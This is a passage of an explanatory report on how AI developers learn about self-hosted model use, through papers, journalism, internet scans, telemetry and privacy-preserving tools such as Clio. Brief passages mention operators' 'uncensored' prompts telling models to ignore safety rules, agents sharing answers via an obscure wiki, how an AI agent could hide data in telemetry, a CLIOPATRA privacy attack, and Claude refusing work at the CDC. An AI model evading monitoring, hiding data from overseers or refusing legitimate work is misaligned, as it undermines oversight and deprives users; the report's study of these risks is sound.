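When a customer does not tell the developer how it uses a model, the developer may still find out in other ways. People who run models on their own machines publish papers about them, talk to reporters and sometimes leave their servers open to the internet by mistake. Researchers can also download an open-weight model and look for its faults. Developers have learned important things in these ways, but usually late, and they cannot choose which uses come to light.

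### ChatBIT

Meta lets anyone download the weights of its Llama models, so it cannot see what people do with them. The best-known military use became public because its developers wrote about it. In June 2024, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a chatbot built on a Llama model, in a defence journal. Two of them worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the other four at civilian universities.

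*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a model meant to help with open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information. The researchers considered existing models too prone to inventing facts, so they collected about 100,000 dialogue records online to make a military dataset and used it to fine-tune a version of Llama with 13 billion weights.

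News reports usually say that ChatBIT was built on Llama 2 13B, but it was probably built on the first Llama. The journal article's abstract names LLaMA-13B. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, Reuters, 1 November 2024), which made ChatBIT widely known, called the Meta model Llama 2 but dated its release to February 2023, when Meta introduced the first version. A developer trying to reproduce a fault needs to know the exact version, and even a journal article and a careful news story leave some doubt about it here.

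Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT had outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, which could be misread as meaning that ChatBIT itself came close to GPT-4. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, identified the comparison as Vicuna-13B, another chatbot that outside developers had built on Llama. Vicuna's makers had asked GPT-4 to grade its answers, and GPT-4 rated them at more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT's. They called this test "fun and non-scientific" in LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023).

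ChatBIT scored 1.6 to 3.2 points higher than Vicuna on four measures that compare an answer's wording with that of a reference answer. A model can score higher on such measures by picking up the phrasing of military texts, without getting more facts right. In one example that Cheung cites, ChatBIT described the US Army Research Laboratory accurately and Vicuna did not, but ChatBIT's makers chose the example. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the data used to train most models. Fine-tuning normally needs far less data than the original training, so the comparison is a little unfair, but the small gains support her doubts about what the researchers had achieved.

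Reuters reporters, not Meta, noticed the Chinese military's use of Meta's model, by reading a paper that had been out since June. When they asked Meta for comment, it replied that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Cheung, whom they quoted, published his own analysis of this and other Chinese papers the same day as the Reuters story. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a longer version of that story, also quotes a Meta spokesperson who called the role of one outdated American model "irrelevant" compared with China's own spending on AI.

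GZERO Media wrote that Meta had taken unspecified action against ChatBIT's developers. In the Reuters story, Meta said only that it took measures to prevent misuse. Action against the developers probably would not have worked, because they already had the weights and Meta had no account to close.

On 4 November, the Monday after the Reuters story, Meta opened Llama to American national security work, which its terms had previously prohibited, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024). In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) named more than a dozen partner companies, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Mobile World Live reported that Meta was extending the offer to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Fortune (2024) called the timing "slightly awkward". ChatBIT may have influenced the announcement,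 but Meta is very unlikely to have recruited all those partners over a weekend.

Giving permission did not let Meta see more of what these users did. IBM, for example, was bringing Llama to national security agencies in data centres the agencies manage themselves. Meta can describe such projects only if its partners tell it about them.

None of this shows that the PLA ever put ChatBIT into service. Cheung reports that the researchers considered it ready for deployment, but they did not say whether anyone had deployed it, and they described strategic planning and command decision-making as uses to explore in future. Reuters could not confirm what the model could do, and neither the researchers nor China's defence ministry replied to its questions.

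Purchasing records come closer to showing real use, because they show that somebody spent money. In *Artificial Eyes*, Haver (2025) used Chinese military papers, patent applications and procurement records to conclude that the PLA had probably bought generative AI for intelligence work. One Chinese contractor claimed to have supplied the PLA with a model based on DeepSeek's. Haver warns that companies selling such tools have reason to exaggerate how well the tools work, and says it is unclear how much the PLA will come to rely on them.

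A developer can still learn about its model from papers like these. Cheung found Chinese researchers complaining that Llama was weak in Chinese and had too little military knowledge. Engineers at AVIC, a Chinese defence conglomerate, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, a use Meta is unlikely to have tested before releasing the model. They reported that using it improved scores in a simulation by about 25 to 31%.

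### Microsoft and Israel's defence ministry

Reporters can learn about a deployment without a published paper if people close to it will talk to them. In 2025, reporters revealed a use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, that Microsoft says it had not known about. Azure is a hosted service, so Microsoft was in a much better position to find out than Meta had been with ChatBIT.

In early 2025, several news organisations reported on the Israeli military's reliance on Microsoft during the war in Gaza. The Associated Press found that the military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of October 2023. It also reported that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate material gathered through mass surveillance. Microsoft conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm, which it did not name (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025, *Microsoft says it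 provided AI to Israeli military for war*).

In May, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had used Microsoft technology to harm people or had broken Microsoft's terms. It also said it could not see what customers did with its software on machines they ran themselves, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. Its reviews covered neither, so the finding applied only to the part of the ministry's work that Microsoft could examine.

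Microsoft had also missed something in that part. On 6 August, The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, a joint investigation with two other publications, revealed that the Israeli surveillance agency Unit 8200 had been using Azure since 2022 to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, millions of them a day. The investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli military intelligence. Some of the sources said officers had used the calls to research bombing targets. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft was working with it on storing or processing data.

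Microsoft opened a new review nine days later. In September, its president, Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's account and had therefore disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI services. Investigators had examined financial statements, internal documents and staff messages, and found information there about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. They had not opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers not to do so in this type of investigation. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

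Much of this evidence must have been in Microsoft's records during the first review, but heavy storage use looks like ordinary business unless someone knows what is being stored. Some employees may have known more than the reviewers did. According to the Guardian, documents suggest that Microsoft engineers understood that the data would include raw intelligence and audio files. Microsoft says it was unaware of any surveillance of civilians. Both accounts could be true if what the engineers knew never reached the people who enforce the terms.

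IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* credits outside journalism for Microsoft's decision, rather than staff criticism or whistle-blowing. Journalism did make the company act, but the journalists relied partly on sources inside it. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* reported that Microsoft would periodically review whether customers were following its terms and would add channels for employees to raise concerns, including anonymously. Those channels would give employees an alternative to going to the press. Some investors have asked Microsoft to go further and publish an assessment of how well it detects human rights abuses by customers such as armies, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). Shareholders are due to vote on the proposal on 8 December 2026.

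Publicity also warns the customer. Law in Action's *Big Tech and Military* reproduces a later Guardian story, which reported that the store of intercepted calls held up to 8,000 terabytes and that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved it out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Microsoft took seven weeks to disable the services, so the recordings were probably already gone.

If Unit 8200 had kept the calls on its own servers, Microsoft would have had no storage records to check and no service to disable. Reporters might still have found Israeli officers willing to talk, but fewer people at Microsoft would have known about it, and they would have had fewer documents to leak.

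### Scanning the internet for exposed servers

Internet scans can find models that their owners have told nobody about. Many people run open-weight models with Ollama, a free program that by default accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the whole internet, and a scanner can then contact it and retrieve a list of its models.

The security company SentinelOne and Censys, which maps devices on the internet, did this for 293 days. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different computers running Ollama in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026), which covered the study, put China's share at a little over 30%.

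Far fewer hosts were online at any one time. More than a third appeared in the scans only once, while about 23,000 that kept reappearing produced roughly three-quarters of the observations. A home computer whose internet address changed could also have counted as two hosts.

An earlier one-day count gives a better idea of how many hosts were open at once. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found Ollama on about 21,100 hosts in September 2025. Many of them, especially on Amazon's network, offered an implausible number of other services, which suggested that they were honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract hackers. Removing the suspicious hosts left about 10,600. SentinelOne does not mention correcting its total of 175,108 for honeypots. If they made up the same share, that total would fall to about 88,000.

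Censys also asked each of the 10,600 hosts about its purpose and its prompt, and about 1,500 answered at least one of the two questions. One model replied with a Bible verse, so it was probably part of a religious chatbot, and several others described helping people with their mental health. A developer can learn roughly what a model is for from answers like these, but not whether it does the job well.

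SentinelOne's figures on the models themselves are more useful to developers. People often compress a model's weights, storing each number with fewer bits, so that it fits on a cheaper machine. Four-bit formats made up 72% of the versions in the scans, against 19% for 16-bit formats. Compression can change a model's answers, so a developer that tests only the uncompressed weights is testing a version that few of these operators run. At least 201 hosts used standard "uncensored" instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules. Nearly half of all hosts in the scans advertised that their models could use tools, such as running code or contacting other software, but the scans could not show what any model had done with them.

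Neither count would include a bank or hospital that ran Ollama behind a firewall. Scans mostly find hobbyists and careless administrators, and nobody knows how many properly protected servers there are, so the 10,600 hosts could be a large or tiny share of all self-hosted models. Even when a scan finds a problem, there may be nobody to notify. SentinelOne could not classify the networks behind 16 to 19% of its results, depending on the method.

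### Clues in malware

Captured malware can also expose a private model. Malware that calls a language model while it runs needs a prompt and a way to reach the model. An analyst who obtains the program may be able to recover both and, if the model's weights are open, can run the prompt again to see how the model responds.

Malware samples reveal how a model was used only when the model is part of the attack software. If a criminal asks a private model to write a program and then sends out the finished code, the code may look much like anyone else's. The prompts, refusals and failed attempts stay on the criminal's computer. A developer that relied on malware samples would learn about requests its model had granted but very little about those it had refused, so it could not tell how well its training was working.

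### What outsiders can learn from open weights

Open weights let outsiders study the model as well as its uses, in some ways better than they could study a hosted model. A company can change or withdraw a hosted model before anyone has confirmed a finding, but a downloaded copy stays the same. Researchers can also run the copy without the developer's filters, so they know that its answers, good or bad, come from the model itself.

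People who have a model's weights can also record its internal activity while it produces a wrong answer, alter part of that activity and check whether the mistake disappears. Users of an ordinary API mostly see text. Examining the model's internal activity may help the developer find the cause of the mistake, which a short support ticket seldom does.

Outsiders can also gather evidence by fine-tuning models themselves. Vicuna's makers said training their chatbot cost around $300. At that price, a university group can find out how easily further training weakens a model's refusals or damages its knowledge of medicine. The model's developer needs to know this because a bank or hospital may fine-tune the same weights and never publish the result.

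Suppose a pharmacologist downloads the model that the military hospital uses and asks it about 5,000 pairs of drugs known to interact dangerously. If it misses 2% of them, she can publish the 100 mistakes with the exact prompts and model version, and the developer can rerun every question the same afternoon. She doesn't need patient data, and the hospital doesn't have to admit anything. She could ask a hosted model the same questions through its API, but she couldn't examine its internals to find the cause of the mistakes, and the company might have replaced the model by the time a colleague wanted to check her results.

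Her list would not cover faults that arise from the hospital's records system, because she cannot see that system. It would help even less with a model like Claude Gov, whose weights the public cannot download. Outside researchers also choose what to study, and they may prefer to work on a striking jailbreak than to check a long list of drug interactions.

Attackers can also use published research about a weakness in an open model to exploit copies that nobody has updated. SentinelOne notes that the exposed hosts overwhelmingly ran a handful of model families in the same formats, so one flaw could affect many of them. Researchers can reduce this danger by telling the developer privately before they publish, which gives the developer time to prepare new weights or a filter.

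### Delay, coverage and bias

These channels differ in how quickly they work and in which uses they miss.

| Channel | Delay | What it tends to find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | For ChatBIT, about five months from the paper to the news, plus the time spent on the research | Work by people who benefit from publishing | Secret projects and everyday office use |
| Journalism and leaks | About three years for Unit 8200's call store | Large, controversial uses that trouble some of the people involved | Ordinary mistakes and small customers |
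| Internet scans | A day for a snapshot, months for a fuller picture | Servers open to the internet | Servers behind firewalls and air gaps |
| Malware samples | Until somebody captures a copy | Malicious programs that call a model | Attackers who use a model only to prepare |
| Research on open weights | Can start on the day of release | Faults that anyone with the weights can reproduce | Faults that depend on private data or tools |

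Only research on the weights is likely to help with an ordinary wrong answer like the pharmacist's. No newspaper would investigate one missed drug interaction, and a scan would not reveal it even if the hospital's server were exposed. Papers and journalism are better at revealing who uses a model and why. Microsoft learned a great deal about Unit 8200's purposes from the Guardian's investigation, but it did not learn how often the translation software made mistakes.

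The overlap between two channels can help estimate how many uses remain hidden, but only if the channels find uses independently. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some and then checking how many of a second catch have marks. Suppose papers reveal 20 military uses of an open model, reporters reveal 10, and two appear in both. The reporters have then found a tenth of the uses in the papers. If they also found a tenth of all uses, the total is about 100.

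The calculation assumes that the two lists are independent, but they often aren't. Reuters learned of ChatBIT from a paper. OECD's *Microsoft Cloud and AI Tools Used in Israeli Mass Surveillance* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, relies on the Guardian's reporting. If reporters found most of their leads in journals, eight uses might appear in both lists instead of two, and the estimate would drop from 100 to 25 even though no more hidden uses had been found.

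## Automatic usage reporting in software that customers run themselves

Papers, leaks and internet scans reveal self-hosted models late and somewhat by chance. Makers of ordinary business software have long had similar trouble seeing how customers use their products, and many build reporting into the program. Their customers have already disputed what the software may send, who receives it and whether they can refuse. An AI developer that wants reports from a bank or a hospital can learn from those disputes.

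### What installed software sends

GitLab, a platform where programmers store and test code, runs either on the company's servers or on the customer's. GitLab's *Customer Product Usage Information* describes what the company collects from customers' own installations. A daily licence check counts the people using the product, so GitLab can charge for extra users. A weekly report called Service Ping contains various settings and feature counters, such as the total number of projects. The counters cover the whole installation, so GitLab can't tell from them what individual users did.

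A crash report gives more detail about one failure. When a tool for the programming language Go crashes, it can record which of its own functions were running and at which line. According to Go's documentation, the record includes nothing from the user's source code. A support bundle contains much more. It is a package of logs that a customer's staff put together when they ask for help, so the vendor gets it only after somebody has noticed a fault.

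Disconnected sites can send some usage data by hand. According to GitLab's *Usage statistics*, an administrator can download the weekly report as a file and upload it from another machine. GitLab's *Service Ping FAQ* says customers may remove sensitive items first. HashiCorp, which makes software for managing computer infrastructure, collects usage figures along with its licence reports. According to HashiCorp's *Anonymous product usage reporting*, customers who turn off automatic reporting supply the figures in a manual report unless they opt out.

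Software with opt-in reporting sends nothing until the customer agrees. With opt-out reporting, it sends data until the customer objects. Mandatory reporting is a condition of using the product. GitLab combines opt-out and mandatory reporting. Paying customers can switch off some counters but not those that GitLab classes as operational. Customers with an offline licence are an exception and can disable the whole report. GitLab asks them to email usage data once a month, but they don't have to.

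### GitLab's reversal in 2019

On 10 October 2019, GitLab announced that its hosted service and its paid self-hosted editions would start tracking what users did. Code in each user's browser would send data to GitLab and possibly to Pendo, an outside analytics company. GitLab argued in *Update on free software and telemetry* (2019) that it needed the data to improve the product faster. Users could avoid the tracking only by turning on Do Not Track in their browser.

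Some of GitLab's own staff objected. The Register's *GitLab pulls U-turn on plan to crank up usage telemetry* (2019) quotes a warning from developer Yorick Peterse that plenty of customers would be unable to use GitLab if it tracked data on their premises. Lukas Eipert, an engineering manager, had already objected in July, on ethical and legal grounds, to replacing anonymous totals with records of individual users' actions. But Paul Machle, the chief financial officer, thought customers should have no choice and called the data collection "a condition of using our product".

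GitLab emailed customers about the plan on 23 October and withdrew it the next day, before it took effect. Sid Sijbrandij, the chief executive, apologised and promised that GitLab's products would not send usage data to an outside analytics company.

He did not promise that GitLab would never track users. Since version 18.0, self-hosted installations have sent GitLab a record of individual actions, such as merging code, almost as soon as they happen. According to GitLab's *Event data*, the software replaces user IDs with pseudonyms and leaves out customers' code, and administrators can switch the reporting off. The data goes only to systems that GitLab controls. GitLab thus obtained much of the detail it had wanted in 2019, but without the outside company and with an off switch. Some customers have switched the reporting off. In Wikimedia's *Disable GitLab 18.0 data collection*, an administrator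 at the organisation behind Wikipedia noticed the change when logging in and proposed turning the reporting off.

### What the Dutch government found in Microsoft Office

The Dutch government discovered that its office software was already sending out far more data than officials knew. In 2018 the justice ministry commissioned a data protection impact assessment (a study of a product's privacy risks) of Microsoft Office. The government had about 300,000 workstations, and most of its organisations installed Office on their own computers and kept their documents in their own data centres.

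Privacy Company found that Office sent Microsoft between 23,000 and 25,000 types of event (*Impact assessment shows privacy risks Microsoft Office ProPlus Enterprise*, 2018). Between 20 and 30 engineering teams worked with the data and could add new types of event at any time. Microsoft encoded the stream, so customers could not inspect it. The data included some content. For example, when a civil servant looked up a word in the online spelling checker, Office also sent some of the surrounding text. Privacy Company warned that Microsoft could end up storing classified information, for instance from email subject lines.

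Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2019), the Dutch justice ministry, told parliament that this collection had broken the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. It also reported that the government had got Microsoft to add a setting that reduces collection to a minimum and a way for customers to check what it collects. A new contract specified what Microsoft could do with the data and gave the government yearly audits. Microsoft made the product changes for business customers worldwide, but the contract protected only the Dutch state.

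The government then had the new version tested. Privacy Company's *New DPIA on Microsoft Office and Windows software* (2019) found no text from documents or emails in the desktop version's telemetry. But it found little difference between the "Required" level of reporting and the lowest level, "Neither", which Microsoft had said would stop reports about use of the installed software. Microsoft replied that it always collected some data about online features and essential services, such as licence checks. Privacy Company's *Assessment MS Office 365 Web & apps* (2020) found file names, file paths and usernames in telemetry from the browser version. Microsoft promised further changes.

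A hospital that turns off reporting in its AI software would be wise to check the network traffic afterward, and again after each update. Few hospitals could afford the kind of testing the Dutch government paid for, or get Microsoft to change a product. Even the Dutch government did not get everything it wanted. Writing for Microsoft in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, Kimmijser (2026) acknowledges that Dutch assessors still see a medium risk in the company keeping diagnostic data from its AI assistant for up to 18 months.

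### The dispute over Go

Russ Cox, the Google engineer who led Go's development, tried to design telemetry limited enough that users would accept having it on by default. *The Design of Transparent Telemetry* (Cox, 2023) proposes that Go's tools keep weekly counts on the user's computer. Each installation would have less than a 2% chance of sending a report in any given week. Reports would include only counters that had passed a public review, with no identifier linking one week's report to the next, and Google would publish every report.

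When Cox announced the plan in *Go and telemetry* (2023), the developer Jan Mercl replied within about half an hour. Mercl liked most of the approach but called opt-out "a non-starter for me". *Google's Go may add telemetry that's on by default* reported that other developers did not trust Google. The Go team argued that an opt-in system would attract too few people to be useful, but Cox changed the design to opt-in sixteen days after the announcement.

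The Go team was partly right to worry about how few people would sign up. The Go Blog's *Telemetry in Go 1.23 and beyond* reports that about 100 people signed up at first, almost none on Windows. A prompt shown to 5% of people using Go in the VS Code editor raised the total to about 1,800 a week, but VS Code users were then overrepresented.

Cox had wanted about 16,000 reports, enough to estimate a percentage to within one point with 99% confidence. If the people reporting were a random sample, the margin of error at that confidence level would be at most about 129/√n percentage points, where n is the number of reports. That is 13 points with 100 reports and 3 points with 1,800. Collecting more reports does not correct for the kinds of user who don't send them.

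Even this small, skewed sample was very useful for finding bugs. Go's programmers had added checks for conditions they believed could never occur, and the reports showed that users were encountering many of those conditions. Some of the resulting faults were subtle, such as missing cross-references or slightly wrong suggestions, which might mildly annoy users but which they would probably not report.

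Nobody was likely to complain about those faults, just as nobody was likely to complain about the pharmacist's missed drug interaction. But Go's programmers could specify in advance what should never happen inside their program. An AI model produces a wrong answer about two medicines in the same way as a right one, so no internal check fails.

### What model-serving software reports

Telemetry from a self-hosted model usually comes from the model server, the program that loads the weights and handles requests. One widely used server, vLLM, sends a report every ten minutes by default. A sample report in vLLM's documentation lists the type and number of graphics chips, the operating system, the vLLM version, various settings and the model's architecture (its basic design). The sample includes no prompts or answers. Administrators can read a copy of the reports on their machine and stop them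 by changing a setting or creating a file called "do_not_track".

NVIDIA's TRT-LLM, another program for running language models, collects similar information and also leaves out prompts and answers. In a request for comments, its developers asked users whether telemetry would be a problem even if they could opt out. It could be, because a security officer may not want the reporting code installed at all.

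Hugging Face's *Collection of Usage Statistics* describes a model server that reports when it starts and stops and sends a signal every 15 minutes in between. The server does this only when it runs in a Docker container, a common way of packaging software. The company's training library sends one report each time somebody sets up a training run, according to Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection*. These reports include the model's architecture and could show how often people fine-tune models of a given design.

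In all these cases, the report goes to the maker of the software. If a hospital runs OpenAI's gpt-oss on vLLM with the default settings, vLLM's developers learn that a machine with certain chips is running a model with the gpt-oss architecture. OpenAI learns nothing from the report unless vLLM's developers share it. A fine-tuned model normally keeps the architecture of the original, so a report from a military chatbot like ChatBIT could look the same as one from an unmodified Llama.

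Applications built on models send their own reports. GitLab's *Data For Product Managers* states that customers cannot block the events recorded when an AI feature uses GitLab's gateway, even if they host the rest of GitLab themselves. But customers whose installations use only self-hosted models can turn off reporting on GitLab's AI features. The reports go to GitLab, whichever company made the model.

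On an air-gapped network, vLLM still writes usage reports to a local file unless someone has disabled reporting, and a staff member could copy the file off the network. The file would help vLLM's developers more than the model's developer, because it records details of the machine but not how the model behaves.

### What counts could reveal about safety

A model's developer could ask for more useful numbers, such as those in the table. To get them, it would need to supply its own server software or persuade the makers of existing servers to add the counters. Some of the numbers would also require a program on the customer's machine that reads each answer and sends out only totals.

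| Count | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | How much use a fault might affect | What people are asking |
| Model version | Which sites still run a faulty version | Whether the fault has hurt anyone there |
| Refusals | A new version that refuses legitimate work | Whether a particular refusal was right |
| Software errors | Broken tools or unsuitable settings | Well-formed answers that are wrong |
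| Filter alerts | A sudden rise in suspicious requests | Whether the requests were really misuse |

Refusals are probably the easiest behaviour to count. If a model's refusal rate at a hospital rose from 2% to 9% on the day the hospital installed a new version, the developer would have good reason to investigate, even without seeing any prompts. Such a count could have revealed Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention before anyone complained.

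Reporting which version each customer runs would help developers get fixes installed. GitLab's software can check with the company for a newer version, and it shows administrators a red warning if theirs has a known vulnerability. A model server could similarly warn a hospital that its model makes dangerous mistakes about certain drugs. The developer would also learn how many copies still needed replacing among the sites that checked for updates.

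Deception, wrong advice and most misuse are much harder to detect from totals. Suppose a model deceives its users in 100 out of a million answers, and a local classifier catches 90% of these cases but wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. It would flag about 10,090 answers, compared with 10,000 if the model had never deceived anyone. Chance typically shifts the total by about 100, so the developer could not detect the deception from the total. On a hosted service, reviewers could read 1,000 of the flagged conversations and expect to find about nine real cases.

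Statistical and cryptographic methods can protect the people counted in usage totals, but someone still has to read the model's answers to determine which alerts were real. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) describes a simple way to do this without telemetry. SURF, the Dutch education sector's technology cooperative, asks institutions that use Copilot to share a copy of every complaint about inaccurate personal data.

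After GitLab adds a new counter, its product managers may also wait months for enough customers to install a version that includes it. GitLab does not receive reports from every customer, so it estimates the missing usage. These estimates may be good enough for deciding which feature to improve, but relying on them would be risky for an AI developer, because the customers that block reports may be the ones whose use is most unusual.

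### Why any outbound path is a possible leak

A report can reveal secrets even if it contains no text. An army might not want outsiders to know how many chips it has, when its machines are running, or that its requests tripled the night before an operation. If the report is sent over the internet, the recipient also sees the network address it came from.

A programming mistake can put content in a usage report that was designed to exclude it. Cox gives the example of a programmer who counts how often people use each software package and accidentally records the names of companies' private packages. Go's design limits what such a mistake can reveal by sending only counters whose names are on an approved list. Microsoft's engineers, by contrast, could add new events to Office's reports without asking customers.

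Allowing the weekly reports out creates a further risk, because an administrator has to permit traffic from the installation to a GitLab address. An intruder who had taken over the reporting program, and could access what it sent, might hide stolen data in the reports. One of GitLab's event records takes up about 10 kilobytes, enough for well over 1,000 words. Text can also be hidden in a list of numbers. Cox expected a Go report to contain up to about 1,000 counts, each stored as a 64-bit number, which is enough for eight characters per count, or about 8,000 in all. An AI agent could conceivably hide data in this way too. OpenAI's agents had already used an obscure German wiki to share answers.

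A developer could reduce this danger by asking for less data. Suppose the military hospital's monthly report consisted of 20 counts, each rounded into one of eight bands. Each count would carry three bits of information and the whole report 60 bits, less than eight characters of text. A security officer could read the report in a minute and carry it out on paper, so the system would need no connection to the developer. The developer would learn roughly how much the hospital used the model, which version it had and whether refusals had risen. It would not learn about the missed drug interaction, which would be counted as a completed request.

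## Privacy-preserving statistics on how a model is used

AI companies already use programs that read conversations and pass on only summaries and totals. If the military hospital ran such a program itself, the developer might learn a good deal about how its model behaves there without receiving any prompts.

### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the best-documented of these programs, which Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. Claude models do most of the reading, in five steps:

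1. Extracting facets. A facet is one attribute of a conversation. Ordinary code works out simple ones, such as the number of messages. For the rest, a small Claude model reads the conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, in at most two sentences. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other proper nouns.
2. Clustering. Another program turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. Clio uses these to sort the conversations into groups, often thousands of them.
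3. Applying minimum group sizes. Clio discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Summarising. A larger Claude model reads a sample of the answers in each group, along with some from neighbouring groups for contrast, and writes a title and a two-sentence description.
5. Checking privacy. Another model scores each description from 1 (identifies one person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes any that contain private information.

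The pharmacist's exchange might become "The user asked whether a patient's medicines interact" and end up in a group about medication advice. Anthropic's analysts would see how many people ask such questions, but not that one of the answers was wrong.

A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so a hospital could probably afford something similar.

### Clio's accuracy and its use for safety

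Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it assigned 94% of them to the right category. On invented conversations about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. To test privacy, they had an AI auditor check 5,000 real conversations for private information. The auditor found it in about 10% of the conversations, in about 1.5% after Clio's first step, and in none of the final descriptions.

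The accuracy tests covered what conversations were about. Safety depends more on how the model behaved, which is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Clio tends to exaggerate problems. It may label a correct answer "overconfidence" because the model didn't hedge, and Claude will find a fault in every conversation if prompted to name one in each.

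Anthropic has used Clio to catch misuse. In one case, Clio grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together and banned them. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected problems after it released a Claude model that could operate a computer desktop, and before the 2024 American elections. Clio also showed that the company's safety classifiers had wrongly flagged advice on CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as harmful, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

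For this safety work, Anthropic turns off Clio's minimum group sizes and final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts, which they need to do before they can ban anyone. Clio's record of catching misuse is therefore weak evidence of how well it would catch misuse with all its privacy protections on.

Anthropic built Clio to analyse conversations it already holds. Clio limits what analysts see, but the text is still on Anthropic's servers. The published research leaves out business customers, and even when Anthropic runs Clio for safety, it excludes trusted organisations with zero data retention. Anthropic can't run Clio on a model that a customer hosts, because it doesn't have the conversations.

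Anthropic has since renamed the program Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups design their own studies. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, and the errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. A developer writing questions for a hospital's traffic would have the same difficulty, unless hospital staff checked the results against the conversations themselves.

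Outsiders have tested the privacy protections with mixed results. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the results of the three studies and failed. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted conversations in a local copy of Clio and got it to reveal the medical history of invented patients in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical on its real service, partly because the planted conversations would have to end up in a random sample of a huge volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that malicious users reportedly already insert conversations on that scale, and that publishing the results gives them more reason to. A hospital with a few thousand conversations a month would get much less protection from the volume of its traffic, although an attacker would first need a way to get text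 into its logs.

### Differential privacy

Clio's privacy depends on several models each working correctly. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that holds however the models behave. A program is differentially private if its results would be almost equally likely with or without any one conversation in the data.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Take two sets of conversations, x and x′, that differ by a single conversation, and any set E of possible results. A program M is differentially private if

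Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The privacy parameter, ε, limits how much one conversation can change the probability of any result, and a smaller value means more privacy. With ε = 1, the probability can change by a factor of at most about 2.7. The other parameter, δ, allows for rare exceptions to this limit, and simple counts don't need it.

The usual way to publish a count under this guarantee is the Laplace mechanism, which adds random noise. In the whole-number version that Liu and colleagues use, the chance of adding z is

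Pr[noise = z] = (1 − e^(−ε)) / (1 + e^(−ε)) × e^(−ε|z|)

Each whole-number step away from zero makes a noise value less likely by a factor of e^ε. Adding one conversation to the data raises the true count by at most one, so it changes the probability of any published count by at most that factor, as differential privacy requires.

With ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the hospital's staff asked the model 3,000 routine questions in a month, the published figure would fall between 2,995 and 3,005 more than 99% of the time. If the model had three serious failures that month, the published count of failures might easily be 1 or 5. About 4% of hospitals with no failures would publish a count of three or more.

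A report of three failures would be some evidence of real failures if the developer were watching only one hospital. But if it were watching 1,000 hospitals, and two of them had really had three failures each, about 36 of the others would also report at least three by chance.

The noise in each count also grows with the number of counts reported. If one conversation can affect five different counts, and the five share a privacy parameter of 1, the standard deviation of each rises to about 7. A hospital with no failures would then report three or more about 30% of the time, so three failures would be hard to tell from none.

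### Why rare failures disappear

Minimum group sizes hide rare events more completely than noise does. If the minimum is 50 conversations, a group of three serious failures never appears in the statistics. Anthropic merges some undersized groups with others, so the three failures might be counted under a title that describes something else.

Differential privacy also needs a threshold, at least for categories that nobody listed in advance, because the appearance of an unusual category could expose the person behind it. Slides from Google, posted in 2026 by the computing association USENIX, show a system that releases counts for "reminder" and "business meeting" but not for "alien encounter". With ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the formula that Liu and colleagues use gives a threshold of 14. A new kind of failure that happened three times would then have about a 1 in 230,000 chance of appearing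 in the results.

This threshold does not apply to failures the developer has listed in advance, because the program publishes a noisy count for every listed category, including those with no cases. Differentially private totals are therefore much better for tracking known faults than for discovering new ones.

### Google's private summaries

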